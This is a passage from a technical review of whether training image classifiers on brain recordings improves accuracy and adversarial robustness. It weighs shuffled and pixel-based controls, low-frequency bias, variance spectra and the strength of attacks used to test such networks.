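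Adding the neural term raised accuracy on clean test pictures from 46.5% to 49.7%, averaged over ten random starts. The gain was smaller with Adam, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam alone brought the ordinary network to 49.2%, and adding the neural term brought it to 50.1%. A routine change of algorithm therefore raised accuracy nearly as much as the monkey data did.

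Federer and colleagues also gave 10% to 50% of the training pictures wrong labels to test whether a network can learn despite mistakes in its training data. Networks trained with the V1 matrix labelled more test pictures correctly than ordinary networks did. When 10% of the labels were wrong, random targets with V1-like statistics also helped. The study measures how well a network generalizes, not how robust it is to altered images, because it did not test noisy pictures or adversarial attacks.

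The researchers built three replacement matrices. For one, they shuffled each neuron's responses separately. For the other two, they drew 39 random numbers per picture, 39 being the average number of neurons recorded in a session. One set of random numbers had the same mean and variance as the V1 data, and the other had the same variance but a mean about ten times as high.

Networks trained on the shuffled matrix were almost as accurate as those trained on the real one. Both random matrices gave lower accuracy than the real data, though the one with V1-like statistics was still better than no extra term. The types of error followed a similar order. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses, and some wrong answers fall within the correct superclass, such as a squirrel labelled as a mouse. These made up 23.9% of errors with both the real and the shuffled matrix, 23.7% with V1-like random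 numbers, 22.6% with the other random numbers and 22.8% with no extra term.

Federer and colleagues conclude that the network learns a useful distribution of activity from the statistics of V1. There may be a simpler explanation. If the entries of two long random vectors have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the cosine between the vectors is approximately

$$S \approx \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

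With V1's mean of 0.495 and standard deviation of 0.582, the expected similarity between two pictures is about 0.42. With a mean of 5, it is 0.99. The second random matrix therefore trained the V1 block to represent every picture in almost the same way, which works against telling them apart. The V1-like matrix only had to avoid this to do better. Training towards a similarity of 0.42 for every pair would show whether V1's statistics matter for any other reason.

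The researchers found that the neural term made the V1 block's outputs vary more from picture to picture. But this variation kept growing as they increased the term's weight, even after accuracy had started to fall, so more variation is not always better.

The near tie between real and shuffled data is also weaker evidence against the cortical signal than it looks, because with about 39 neurons per session, the real similarity matrix may have contained little reliable information about the pictures. Li and colleagues recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time, and in their study the real similarities clearly beat the shuffled ones.

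### A larger gain, and a tie with random numbers

Pirlot and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, thought that similarity matching limited the method. It makes a whole layer resemble about a hundred neurons that respond to only part of the visual field. It also can't capture complicated relationships between the two sets of activity, and in the earlier study it weighted noisy neurons as heavily as reliable ones. They replaced it with DCCA, which can ignore features in one set of activity that have no counterpart in the other.

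They used recordings from the same source, now with 956 images that included simple gratings. Averaging over 20 showings of each image reduced the noise. They then compressed each of the ten sessions to 80 numbers per image, for 800 in total. The loss divided the network's effort between the two tasks:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{DCCA}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{task}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, CORnet-Z's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 47.4% to 52.3%, a larger gain than in the earlier study. The share of pictures it put in the right superclass rose from 59% to 64.5%.

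The best network trained on shuffled responses was within 0.4 percentage points of the best one trained on real responses. At least 4.5 points of the 4.9-point gain therefore required no information about which response belonged to which image. Random numbers worked nearly as well, whether or not they had the mean and variance of the V1 data. More brain-like data did give better results, with real responses best and generic random numbers worst, but the differences were small.

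Random numbers made the classifier five points better, which is a little odd. Part of the reason may be that the DCCA objective is easy to satisfy. Pirlot and colleagues computed the correlations over batches of 50 images, with ten numbers on each side. In samples that small, the strongest canonical correlation between unrelated numbers is typically about 0.8, so the loss doesn't separate real targets from meaningless ones very sharply.

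The gain could also come from smaller classification updates instead of the targets. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the classification loss counts half as much as in the baseline, which halves the classification updates under plain gradient descent. Smaller updates often lead to a better final result. The baseline stopped improving after about 40 epochs, while the regularized networks improved by about five more points. Training the baseline with half the learning rate would be an easy way to test this explanation.

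The real data seemed to matter more under attack. Against FGSM, the best network trained on real responses was more robust than the best one trained on shuffled responses, and Pirlot and colleagues conclude that the brain's detailed representation of images provides some protection. However, these two networks had different values of $\lambda$, 0.5 and 0.75. When the supplement compares the targets with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.75, real responses give the most protection against weak attacks, but generic random numbers give more against stronger ones.

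Both kinds of random numbers also gave more protection than shuffled responses against the stronger attacks. The researchers suspect that shuffled responses have a structure that conflicts with the one the network learns from the images. If so, shuffled responses are not a neutral target, and the gap between real and shuffled responses overstates what the cortex contributed. Random numbers are a fairer comparison here, and real responses gave more protection than they did only against weak, one-step attacks.

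### Statistics can also come from the brain

A training target can come from research on the cortex without containing information about individual pictures. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) started from a regularity that earlier experimenters had found in mouse V1. Principal component analysis splits a population's activity into independent patterns and ranks them by how much they vary across pictures. In mouse V1, the variance of the $n$th pattern is roughly proportional to $1/n$, so the tenth has about a tenth of the variance of the first. According to the theory behind this work, if the variance declined much more slowly, fine details would have so much weight that tiny changes to a picture could greatly alter the response.

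Nassar and colleagues trained artificial networks to have the same decline and found that these networks resisted adversarial attacks better. Pirlot and colleagues note that the test covered only handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than photographs. Still, neuroscience supplied a useful principle that could be applied without training on brain recordings. Li and colleagues hoped to find such a principle for their own method.

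Shuffling whole patterns leaves this decline unchanged, because the set of patterns stays the same. A network trained on targets shuffled this way could still benefit from a real property of the cortex. But that property can't explain the accuracy gains with independent random numbers, because their variance is spread almost evenly over all directions.

### Replacing the mouse with pixels

Attias and colleagues took the opposite approach and kept the information about pictures while removing the neural data. They refitted predictive models to Li and colleagues' recordings and compared the resulting similarities with similarities computed directly from the photographs. To get the pixel similarity of two photographs, they listed each one's brightness values, subtracted the mean, and took the cosine between the lists.

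The pixel-based and V1-based similarities had a correlation of 0.83, so pixel similarity accounts for about 69% of the variance in the targets meant to carry information from the mouse's visual cortex. The V1-based similarities did span a wider range. Attias and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that early visual cortex roughly preserves the pixel similarity between images. But they compared pixels with the output of a small, heavily regularized convolutional network, not with the neurons directly, and that network may have made the similarities more pixel-like than they are in the mouse. This makes little difference to explaining the robustness gain, because the classifier learned from the network's output either way.

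They then trained ResNet18 on grayscale CIFAR-10 with Li and colleagues' loss, using pixel similarities as the targets. This gave some protection against Gaussian noise and the Boundary Attack. That attack is the original form of the one used in the mouse study, and it needs only the network's predicted labels and no gradients. Plain pixel similarities did not help against FGSM perturbations computed on another, unregularized network.

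The method worked better after they reduced every target to one of three values. If $p_{ij}$ is the pixel similarity of photographs $i$ and $j$, and $h$ is a threshold, the target $T_{ij}$ is

$$T_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1, & p_{ij} > h \\ 0, & -h \leq p_{ij} \leq h \\ -1, & p_{ij} < -h \end{cases}$$

In most experiments the threshold was 0.8, so three pairs of photographs with pixel similarities of 0.85, 0.4 and −0.9 would have targets of 1, 0 and −1. (The actual targets stop just short of 1 and −1 because the arctanh in the loss is infinite at those values.) Two photographs with a similarity of 0.85 have nearly the same layout of light and dark, and the rule trains the network to represent them as if one were a slightly altered copy of the other. A pair at −0.9 is close to a picture and its photographic negative. The photographs in the pair at 0.4 moderately resemble each other, but the rule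 ignores this and trains the network to make their representations perpendicular.

Networks trained on these crude targets were about as robust to Gaussian noise and the Boundary Attack as networks trained on the mouse-derived similarities. They also resisted the transferred FGSM perturbations better than unregularized networks. Neither method helped against SimBA, another black-box attack. With ImageNet photographs as the regularizing set, training put all the weight on layers 1 and 5, and Li and colleagues' networks had also mostly used early layers.

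The method is far less demanding without neural recordings. Attias and colleagues saw meaningful gains with 100 regularizing photographs (4,950 pairs), while the mouse study used 5,000 photographs. The photographs could come from the classification dataset, and the method also worked in colour.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that mouse V1 gave the network something engineers couldn't have supplied. It doesn't rule out a contribution from the cortex, though. Plain pixel similarities helped less than the mouse-derived ones, so the mouse-derived ones must differ in some useful way. The difference could be visual information in the 31% of the variance that pixels don't account for, or just the wider range of values, which thresholding stretches even further. Stretching the pixel similarities to the same range as the mouse-derived ones, without a threshold, would help distinguish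 these explanations.

It is also unclear how much the pixels matter. Few pairs of unrelated photographs are likely to have a similarity above 0.8 or below −0.8, so most of the targets are probably 0. The network may benefit mainly from making its representations of different pictures perpendicular, regardless of which pictures they are. Assigning the same proportions of 1, 0 and −1 to random pairs would test this. The comparison with the neural targets is also slightly uneven, because the threshold gave the researchers an extra setting to choose. They chose it by requiring a network to keep at least 90% of the unregularized network's clean accuracy and do better on altered pictures.

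### Why the controls disagree

| Study and source of targets | What improved | Replacement | How much of the gain remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, mouse V1 | Resistance to attack | Shuffled similarities | About half |
| Attias and colleagues, mouse V1 | Resistance to noise and the Boundary Attack | Thresholded pixel similarities | About all |
| Federer and colleagues, macaque V1 | Clean accuracy | Shuffled responses | Nearly all |
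| Pirlot and colleagues, macaque V1 | Clean accuracy | Shuffled responses or random numbers | Nearly all |
| Safarani and colleagues, macaque V1 | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | Shuffled responses | None |
| Jain and colleagues, macaque V1, V4 and IT (VICReg) | Accuracy on four corruptions | Shuffled responses | Significantly less on three of the four |
| Shao and colleagues, seven human areas | Resistance to attack | Shuffled responses or an untrained predictor | None |

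Gains in clean accuracy remained almost unchanged after shuffling, but gains in robustness shrank or disappeared. This would make sense if almost any extra constraint reduces overfitting in a small network, while resisting attacks takes something more specific. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that generic regularizers did little against attacks.

But the studies also used different losses, which could explain much of the same pattern. Safarani and colleagues and Shao and colleagues trained an output to predict the responses. Such an output can deal with shuffled targets by predicting their average, which would explain why shuffling left no gain. A similarity loss has no separate output that can do this, so the layer itself has to change. Shuffled targets could therefore still act as a regularizer in the mouse study and in Federer and colleagues' experiments. Guo and colleagues' work with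 scalp recordings doesn't fully fit this explanation, since they trained networks to predict responses and still found some gain after shuffling.

The failure of shuffled controls is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the gain comes from the cortical signal. A better control needs targets that a network can learn from the pictures but that contain nothing from a brain. The untrained predictor in the fMRI study and the VGG19 similarities in the mouse study come close to this, and neither improved robustness as much as the brain data did. The thresholded pixel similarities did match the brain data, for the kind of robustness that mouse V1 provided.

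That result is weak evidence about later visual areas. If a llama moves from the left of a picture to the right, the two pictures may have almost no pixel similarity, while many IT neurons respond much as before. Pixel similarity is therefore a plausible stand-in for V1 but a poor one for IT. It also can't easily explain why human TO gave more protection than V1. If pixel similarity produced the gain, V1 should have done best, because it is the area that most resembles pixels.

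Federer and colleagues tried V4 and IT recordings with the deeper layers of CORnet-Z, and accuracy fell below the baseline. They had not searched thoroughly for the best weight or duration of the neural term, and the data came from another laboratory that had processed them differently. They also suggest that later neurons may be too specialized to help with a new set of objects. The evidence for using later areas therefore comes from the experiments that measured robustness, which used other losses and, in the human study, far more data.

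Other substitutes for IT might still work, such as the late layers of an ordinary image classifier, which also tolerate changes in position and require no brain recordings. To find out whether TO or IT adds anything, researchers could train one network on predicted brain responses and another on late-layer features from a standard classifier, matching the number of targets and how easy they are to learn. If the network trained on brain responses were still clearly more robust, neither generic regularization nor ordinary object features could account for the difference.

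## Whether a shift to coarser image detail explains the gain

A network trained on brain responses could become harder to fool simply because it responds less to fine detail. An object's outline and broad areas of light and dark are mostly in an image's low spatial frequencies, while a perturbation that pushes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions is mostly in the high ones. A network that in effect averages neighbouring pixels cancels much of such a perturbation but keeps enough information to classify the object. In 2023, Li and colleagues proposed that neural regularization works partly by passing the cortex's bias toward low frequencies on to the network.

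Ordinary blurring gives a sense of how strong the effect can be. A Gaussian blur with a width of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the amplitude of a wave by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

where $f$ is the wave's frequency in cycles per pixel. Take a blur of 1.5 pixels and a CIFAR picture, which is 32 pixels wide. A wave that repeats four times across the picture keeps half its amplitude, one that repeats eight times keeps 6%, and a pattern of alternating pixels all but disappears. An attacker who spends the budget on fine patterns wastes it.

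### Measuring which frequencies a network relies on

Researchers use adversarial attacks to find which level of image detail a network is most sensitive to, because the most harmful perturbation of a given size is concentrated there. Suppose the score of a wrong class rises by 3 for each unit of a coarse wave added to the image, and by 1 for each unit of a fine wave. For a given L2 norm, the most harmful perturbation combines the coarse and fine waves with amplitudes in a ratio of 3 to 1. Power is the square of amplitude, so the coarse wave has 90% of the perturbation's power.

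To measure reliance, researchers collect perturbations $\delta$ that fool the network and take the Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}(\delta)$, which gives the strength of every wave in them. The share of power in a frequency band $B$ is then

$$\text{share}(B) = \frac{\sum_{(u,v)\in B} |\mathcal{F}(\delta)(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{(u,v)} |\mathcal{F}(\delta)(u,v)|^2}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical frequencies, and $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ is the fineness of the wave whatever its orientation. Strictly, this measures sensitivity to small changes, which need not match what the network uses to recognize an object.

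Li and colleagues summarized each spectrum by its half-power frequency, the frequency below which half of the perturbation's power lies. This was 0.442 cycles per pixel for an ordinary ResNet18 and 0.316 for one trained on the mouse similarities, or about 14 and 10 cycles across a CIFAR picture. For random noise spread evenly over all frequencies, it would be about 0.40, because a picture can contain many more distinct fine waves than coarse ones.

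They also ran a check that doesn't depend on attacks. They made hybrid images from the low frequencies of one picture and the high frequencies of another from a different class, and varied the cutoff frequency between the two. A network that relies more on coarse information should switch to the first picture's label at a lower cutoff. The mouse-regularized network switched at about 6 cycles per image, and the ordinary one at about 8.4.

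The results for macaque V1 fit the hypothesis less well. A VGG19 co-trained on macaque responses had a half-power frequency of 0.306, compared with 0.316 for its baseline, a difference well within the variation between images. Its switching point on hybrid images also moved less than the mouse network's. Yet the median perturbation needed to fool the macaque network rose by a third, from 1.84/255 to 2.46/255. Li and colleagues suspect that macaque V1 also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency, which agrees with the result of Safarani and colleagues' spectral control.

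They explain the difference between the species by the neurons' preferred frequencies, which are about 0.04 cycles per degree of visual angle in mouse V1 and 2.43 in macaque V1. The photographs were about 67.5 degrees high for the mice and 6.7 for the macaques, which works out to 2.7 and 16.3 cycles per image. The displayed size of the photographs therefore partly determines how coarse the training signal is. If the macaques had seen much smaller photographs, their V1 might have given the network a stronger low-frequency bias.

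### Blurring in place of brain data

If reliance on coarse detail protects these networks, other robust networks should show it too. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues compared six ordinary networks with nine robust ones that had not learned from neural data, seven of them adversarially trained and two trained to withstand common corruptions. All nine had lower half-power frequencies than the ordinary networks, and networks with lower frequencies required larger perturbations to make them misclassify images.

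Li and colleagues then built the preference for coarse detail directly into two networks. One applied a fixed 1.5-pixel blur to each picture before passing it to a ResNet18. The other first reduced each picture to the 512 patterns, mainly coarse ones, that account for most of the variation between training pictures. Both kept a clean accuracy of about 90%, and they report that both were about as robust as more sophisticated methods.

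As the researchers widened the blur, accuracy on corrupted pictures rose and then fell as the network lost too much information. On CIFAR-10, most of the other networks lay close to the blurred networks' curve, except those trained specifically to handle corruptions. On ImageNet, the other networks lay further from the curve. The adversarially trained networks there were less accurate on corrupted pictures than the ordinary network, even though they relied more on low frequencies.

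Li and colleagues did not compare the mouse-regularized network with the blurred networks, because it worked on grayscale pictures and the blurred networks used colour. They showed that the mouse network prefers low frequencies and that blurring can make a network robust, but not that a blurred network with the same preference would be as robust as the mouse network. Their evidence supports the hypothesis in their abstract that this preference partly explains the mouse network's robustness, but not the stronger claim in their discussion that it is the main explanation.

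A preference for coarse detail also does little against a large attack. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with the high frequencies removed. The network relied on low frequencies, since restoring the fine detail in the test pictures barely changed its accuracy. Under a 20-step PGD attack, it labelled only 0.05% of the pictures correctly, compared with 51.69% for an adversarially trained network. The perturbations had shifted to the low frequencies, where this network was sensitive.

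The test by Huang and colleagues rules out coarse detail alone as a route to strong robustness, but not as an explanation for the smaller gains from neural data. The test used an attack budget of 8/255, and half of the attacks on the mouse-regularized network succeeded at only 2.89/255, so that network would probably have failed the test almost as badly.

Blurring images can also produce behaviour that looks like a benefit of training on brain data. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred only the test pictures shown to a large, already trained image model. When shape and texture conflicted, the model followed shape in 96% of its decisions, up from 60%. Its errors also became more like people's, with agreement rising from 0.28 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy on unusual and distorted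 pictures fell from 78% to 72%. Researchers have reported greater reliance on shape and more human-like errors in brain-trained networks too, but neither result shows on its own that a network has learned more than a preference for coarse detail.

### The band that people use

Another explanation competes with the low-frequency account. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies people need to recognize objects. They showed 14 people low-contrast grayscale photographs from 16 categories and added noise confined to one octave (a range whose highest frequency is twice its lowest). For each of seven such bands, they estimated how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band makes people fail, they must depend on that band.

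People depended on a single frequency band about one octave wide, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, and noise well outside it hardly affected them. This "human channel" is as wide as the one people use to read letters. It contains finer detail than the low frequencies in Li and colleagues' hypothesis, which suggests that a brain-like network might not simply prefer the coarsest information.

In the same test, 76 artificial networks had channels between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide. In Subramanian and colleagues' data, as adversarial training made networks more robust, it also widened their channels and moved them further from the human one. This trend counts against their suggestion that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. It is also hard to reconcile with Shao and colleagues' later citation of the study as evidence that concentrating on the human channel goes with robustness.

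### Training a network to prefer a band

A blur keeps some of both bands, so a gain from blurring could come from either. On a 224-pixel ImageNet picture, the 1.5-pixel blur leaves 50% of the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and 6% at 56 cycles. In 2026, Shao and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations, starting with the networks they had guided with human fMRI responses.

The researchers attacked the seven guided networks and their four comparison networks with PGD at a budget of 4/255 and kept the perturbations that changed a correct answer, about 1,900 per network. They then measured how the share of perturbation power in each frequency band differed from that of the unguided network. In more robust networks, the perturbations had a larger share of their power in the human channel (rank correlation 0.98) and below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87). They had a smaller share in the finest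 octave, from 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81), but also between 7 and 14 cycles (−0.67), so the shift was not simply from fine to coarse. L2 attacks and FGSM gave similar profiles.

These correlations are not fully independent. The shares add up to 100%, so a smaller share in the finest octave means a larger share elsewhere. Each correlation is also based on only ten networks, each trained once.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained new networks to prefer particular bands without using any brain data. Randomizing the phases of the waves in a picture turns it into cloudy noise with the same contrast at every frequency. The researchers did this only outside a chosen band. For a wave with original phase $\phi$ and a random phase $\phi_r$, the new phase is

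$$\phi' = \angle\big(M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\, e^{i\phi_r}\big)$$

where $\angle$ gives the angle of a complex number, and $M$ is 1 inside the band, 0 far outside it and in between near the edges. Filtering out the other frequencies would have been simpler, but it only removes information and does not penalize a network for responding to those frequencies. Scrambled frequencies still contain contrast that has nothing to do with the label, so a network has to learn to ignore them. When Shao and colleagues tried filtering, it shifted the networks' preferences less precisely and did not improve robustness.

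They trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on the 50 ImageNet categories from the earlier study, usually scrambling 30% or 50% of the training pictures. Each condition used five random seeds. The test pictures were altered only by the attack. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against PGD budget.

| Part of the picture left intact | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
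|---|---|
| Human channel only | Clearly lower, and lower still with more scrambling |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image only | Similar or slightly higher |
| Frequencies that a 1.5-pixel blur keeps | Similar or slightly higher |
| Frequencies that a mixture of blurs keeps | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some pictures, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
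| Everything except below 3.5 cycles per image | Lower, by a larger amount |

Imposing the band with the near-perfect correlation made networks less robust, even though measurements confirmed that the networks had shifted towards it. Combining it with the low frequencies, which gave a profile more like that of the guided networks, didn't help either. Scrambling only the human channel did some harm, but less than scrambling the lowest frequencies.

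Low frequencies did better, but the gain in robustness was small for the size of the shift. For a fair comparison with the guided networks, Shao and colleagues trained another set of low-frequency networks, following the original recipe as closely as possible and using the same kind of pretrained starting point. The network that favoured frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the guided networks, but was no more robust than any of the seven guided networks. The one trained with a mixture of blur profiles shifted up to four times as far and was about as robust as the LO-guided network, which had shifted only minimally.

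This is good evidence that the guided networks' small shift can't account for most of their robustness. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift is mainly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. But "modest" slightly understates the low-frequency gain. In the 2024 study, guidance by LO gave more protection than guidance by V1, V2 or V4, so a network without brain data matched one of the better brain-guided networks. Engineers who care more about robustness than about its explanation might reasonably choose the scrambled pictures.

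The researchers also compared the networks' representations of 1,000 photographs with those in human V1, V4 and TO. Most of the frequency-biased networks were about as similar to the brain as ordinary ones. The strongest mixture of blur profiles slightly increased similarity to V1 and V4, but by far less than brain guidance did. The guided networks had an advantage because they were trained to match those areas. Still, the comparison shows that a preference for certain frequencies doesn't by itself make a network's representations brain-like, since networks that rely on the same frequencies can extract different features from them.

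Some doubts remain about the scrambling itself, because scrambled pictures are harder to learn from and the robustness score is not adjusted for clean accuracy. A network that learned less would therefore score lower whatever frequencies it preferred. This matters most for the human-channel result, where scrambling destroyed both the coarse layout and the finest detail. Shao and colleagues also point out that they changed the preferences of the network as a whole, while neurons within a single brain area prefer many different frequencies. Li and colleagues' fixed blur removes fine detail from every image, including the attacked ones, whereas training on scrambled pictures only discourages a network from using that detail.

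The reverse experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could guide a network with TO responses while penalizing departures from an unguided network's frequency profile. If the robustness survived, the shift would be unnecessary for the gain. If it disappeared, the shift would matter, though perhaps only in combination with the right features.

### Mouse V1 may be a different case

Shao and colleagues' results concern networks guided by human fMRI at a late layer, where V1 gave the least protection. They may not apply when recordings from mouse V1 constrain an early layer. The low-frequency account is much stronger there because the shift is larger and, according to Li and colleagues' analysis of its main components, the mouse similarity matrix mostly reflects coarse patterns. The account would also explain why pixel similarities worked as a substitute. Natural images have most of their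 contrast at low frequencies, so the pixel similarity of two photographs depends mainly on how similar their coarse layouts are.

An independent test of the mouse-regularized network supports this reading. Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, measured its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Corruption | Ordinary network | Mouse-regularized network |
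|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 41.3% | 66.4% |
| Impulse noise | 49.5% | 63.5% |
| Fog | 88.3% | 71.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Average of 15 | 72.3% | 70.6% |

The network did better on noise, which has a lot of fine detail, and worse on fog and reduced contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies. A network that relied too heavily on coarse information would show this pattern. The brain-trained network's average was slightly below the ordinary network's, whereas Li and colleagues found a higher average for mouse regularization on grayscale pictures.

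Machiraju and colleagues instead credit a mix of low and middle frequencies with helping biologically inspired networks handle fog and contrast changes. They tested four such networks on blurred pictures and found that accuracy rose most when they restored the middle frequencies. Their explanation can't account for the mouse network's results, since that network did worse than its baseline on both fog and contrast changes.

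For macaque V1, the small change in the perturbation spectrum and the larger gain in robustness suggest that something besides a shift to coarser detail contributes. Nobody has repeated the scrambling experiment for either kind of V1 data. The most useful version would be to train low-frequency networks until their half-power frequency matches the mouse-regularized network's, then attack both on the same grayscale pictures.

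### How quickly the variance declines

The other candidate explanation with direct experimental support is the $1/n$ spectrum of mouse V1, in which the variance of the $n$th pattern of activity falls roughly as $1/n$. In theory, if the images vary along $d$ dimensions, this variance must fall faster than $n^{-(1+2/d)}$ for the response to change smoothly with the image. When $d$ is large, $1+2/d$ is just above 1, so V1 seems to encode about as much detail as it can while still responding smoothly.

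Nassar and colleagues trained their digit classifiers with a penalty for departing from this spectrum from the tenth pattern onward. In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty improved robustness to both FGSM and 40-step PGD. In a deeper network without convolutions, applying the penalty to only the last hidden layer had no effect, but applying it to all three hidden layers helped. Forcing the middle layer to give every pattern equal variance made the network fragile, and correcting the last layer's spectrum did not fix this.

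That result suggests that using neural regularization to make a late layer more brain-like may offer little protection if an earlier layer has already amplified tiny differences. In Nassar and colleagues' convolutional network, however, regularizing only the last layer worked about as well as regularizing all of them.

The experiment also showed that a $1/n$ spectrum isn't necessary for robustness. The researchers trained other networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which directly discourages sensitivity to small changes. These networks were more robust to attack, but their spectra did not follow $1/n$.

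An exponent of 1 is also not generally the best choice. In *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022) trained small networks with a range of target exponents. Networks without convolutions were most robust at exponents of about 2 to 3. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 was most robust at about 3 but most accurate on clean pictures below 1. The two studies' results are hard to reconcile in detail, because Nassar and colleagues' penalty made their shallow network more robust while spreading its variance over more patterns, whereas a higher exponent concentrates variance in fewer patterns.

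The spectrum and frequency accounts may partly describe the same thing, since the later patterns in V1 tend to encode finer detail. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, found that variance declined slightly faster from one pattern to the next in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones, and that fewer units in the adversarially trained networks preferred high frequencies. But their exponents for the decline in variance were still well below 1. Adversarial training produced both changes along with the robustness, so the study doesn't show whether either change causes robustness.

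Even the brain's $1/n$ spectrum may have another purpose. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, explain it as the best trade-off between energy use and coding efficiency. They proved that a large population of neurons can represent an image reliably even when its response is extremely sensitive to small changes. But their proof concerns the information available in the population, and a classifier that reads out that information could still be easy to fool.

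Shao and colleagues favour their earlier geometric explanation, that the robustness comes from compact, separable categories. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) offers some independent support. It proposes training each layer with attention to this geometry, and links the weaker robustness of ordinary training to variance that declines too slowly among the later patterns. The geometric account would also explain why the frequency shift correlates so well with robustness but improves it so little when imposed. Coarse shape stays fairly constant as an object moves or the light changes, while fine texture varies unpredictably. A network that learned compact categories would therefore rely more on coarse shape, but forcing that reliance would not necessarily make its categories compact.

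## Whether the gains survive strong attacks

Researchers can only measure adversarial robustness with attacks, and a network may withstand an attack because the attack is weak. Let $R(\epsilon)$ be the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget $\epsilon$, and let $A(\epsilon)$ be its accuracy under one particular attack. Then

$$R(\epsilon) \leq A(\epsilon)$$

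because the attack may miss perturbations that would have worked. A regularizer that raises $A$ may have raised $R$ as well, or it may only have made the harmful perturbations harder to find.

### What makes an attack strong

A gradient attack such as PGD can fail by stopping too early, which more steps would fix. It can also get stuck at a local maximum of the loss where the model still classifies the picture correctly. Restarting from other random points within the allowed perturbation helps with that. Using several different attacks also helps, since a picture counts as robust only if it survives all of them. If each of two attacks leaves accuracy at 50% but only 40% of the pictures survive both, robust accuracy is at most 40%.

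*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who ask researchers to use a diverse set of attacks, confirm that the attacks have converged and adapt them to the defence. An adaptive attack exploits knowledge of how the defence works. For example, if a network randomly resizes each picture before classifying it, the attacker can average the gradient over many random resizings.

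Simple sanity checks can also reveal a failing attack. Accuracy should fall smoothly to zero as the budget grows, which *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) confirmed for a network trained with a penalty on the size of its gradients. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so if a network still seems accurate at that budget, the attack must be failing. White-box attacks, which can use the network's gradients, should also do at least as well as black-box attacks, which can't. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing toolkit, looks for large discrepancies between the two.

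### How a network can hide its gradients

Gradient masking can come from something as trivial as the scale of a network's scores. With two classes, the classification loss depends only on the margin $m$ by which the correct class's score exceeds the other one:

$$L = \ln(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At a margin of 2, the slope is about −0.12, which an attacker can follow. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change how the network labels any picture, so the same perturbations still fool it. But the margin becomes 200 and the slope shrinks to around $-10^{-87}$, which is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to store. The computer rounds it to zero, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow, and the network looks far more robust than it is.

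An attacker can get around this with a loss that ignores scale, such as the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct class's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If one network gives the correct class a score of 5 and two others 3 and 1, the DLR is −0.5. If another network gives them scores of 500, 300 and 100, the DLR is still −0.5, so the attack works equally well on both networks.

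Many defences have hidden their gradients in more complicated ways, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three. Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, some add randomness, and some chain together so many computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or explodes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed an attack technique for each case. They tried the techniques on nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and circumvented seven.

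After that, researchers proposing defences began to test them with adaptive attacks, but these often weren't good enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more defences, even though each had been published with an attempt at an adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Wieland Brendel, one of the four authors, also co-wrote the mouse study, which therefore had unusually expert help with its attacks.

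### AutoAttack and the current benchmark

The usual automated test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the ordinary classification loss and the other using a DLR loss to target particular wrong labels. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error.

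Combining several attacks can lower accuracy much further than a single attack does. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, which combines attacks, at the same perturbation budget. Another network, trained on FGSM examples at 8/255, classified 84.89% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

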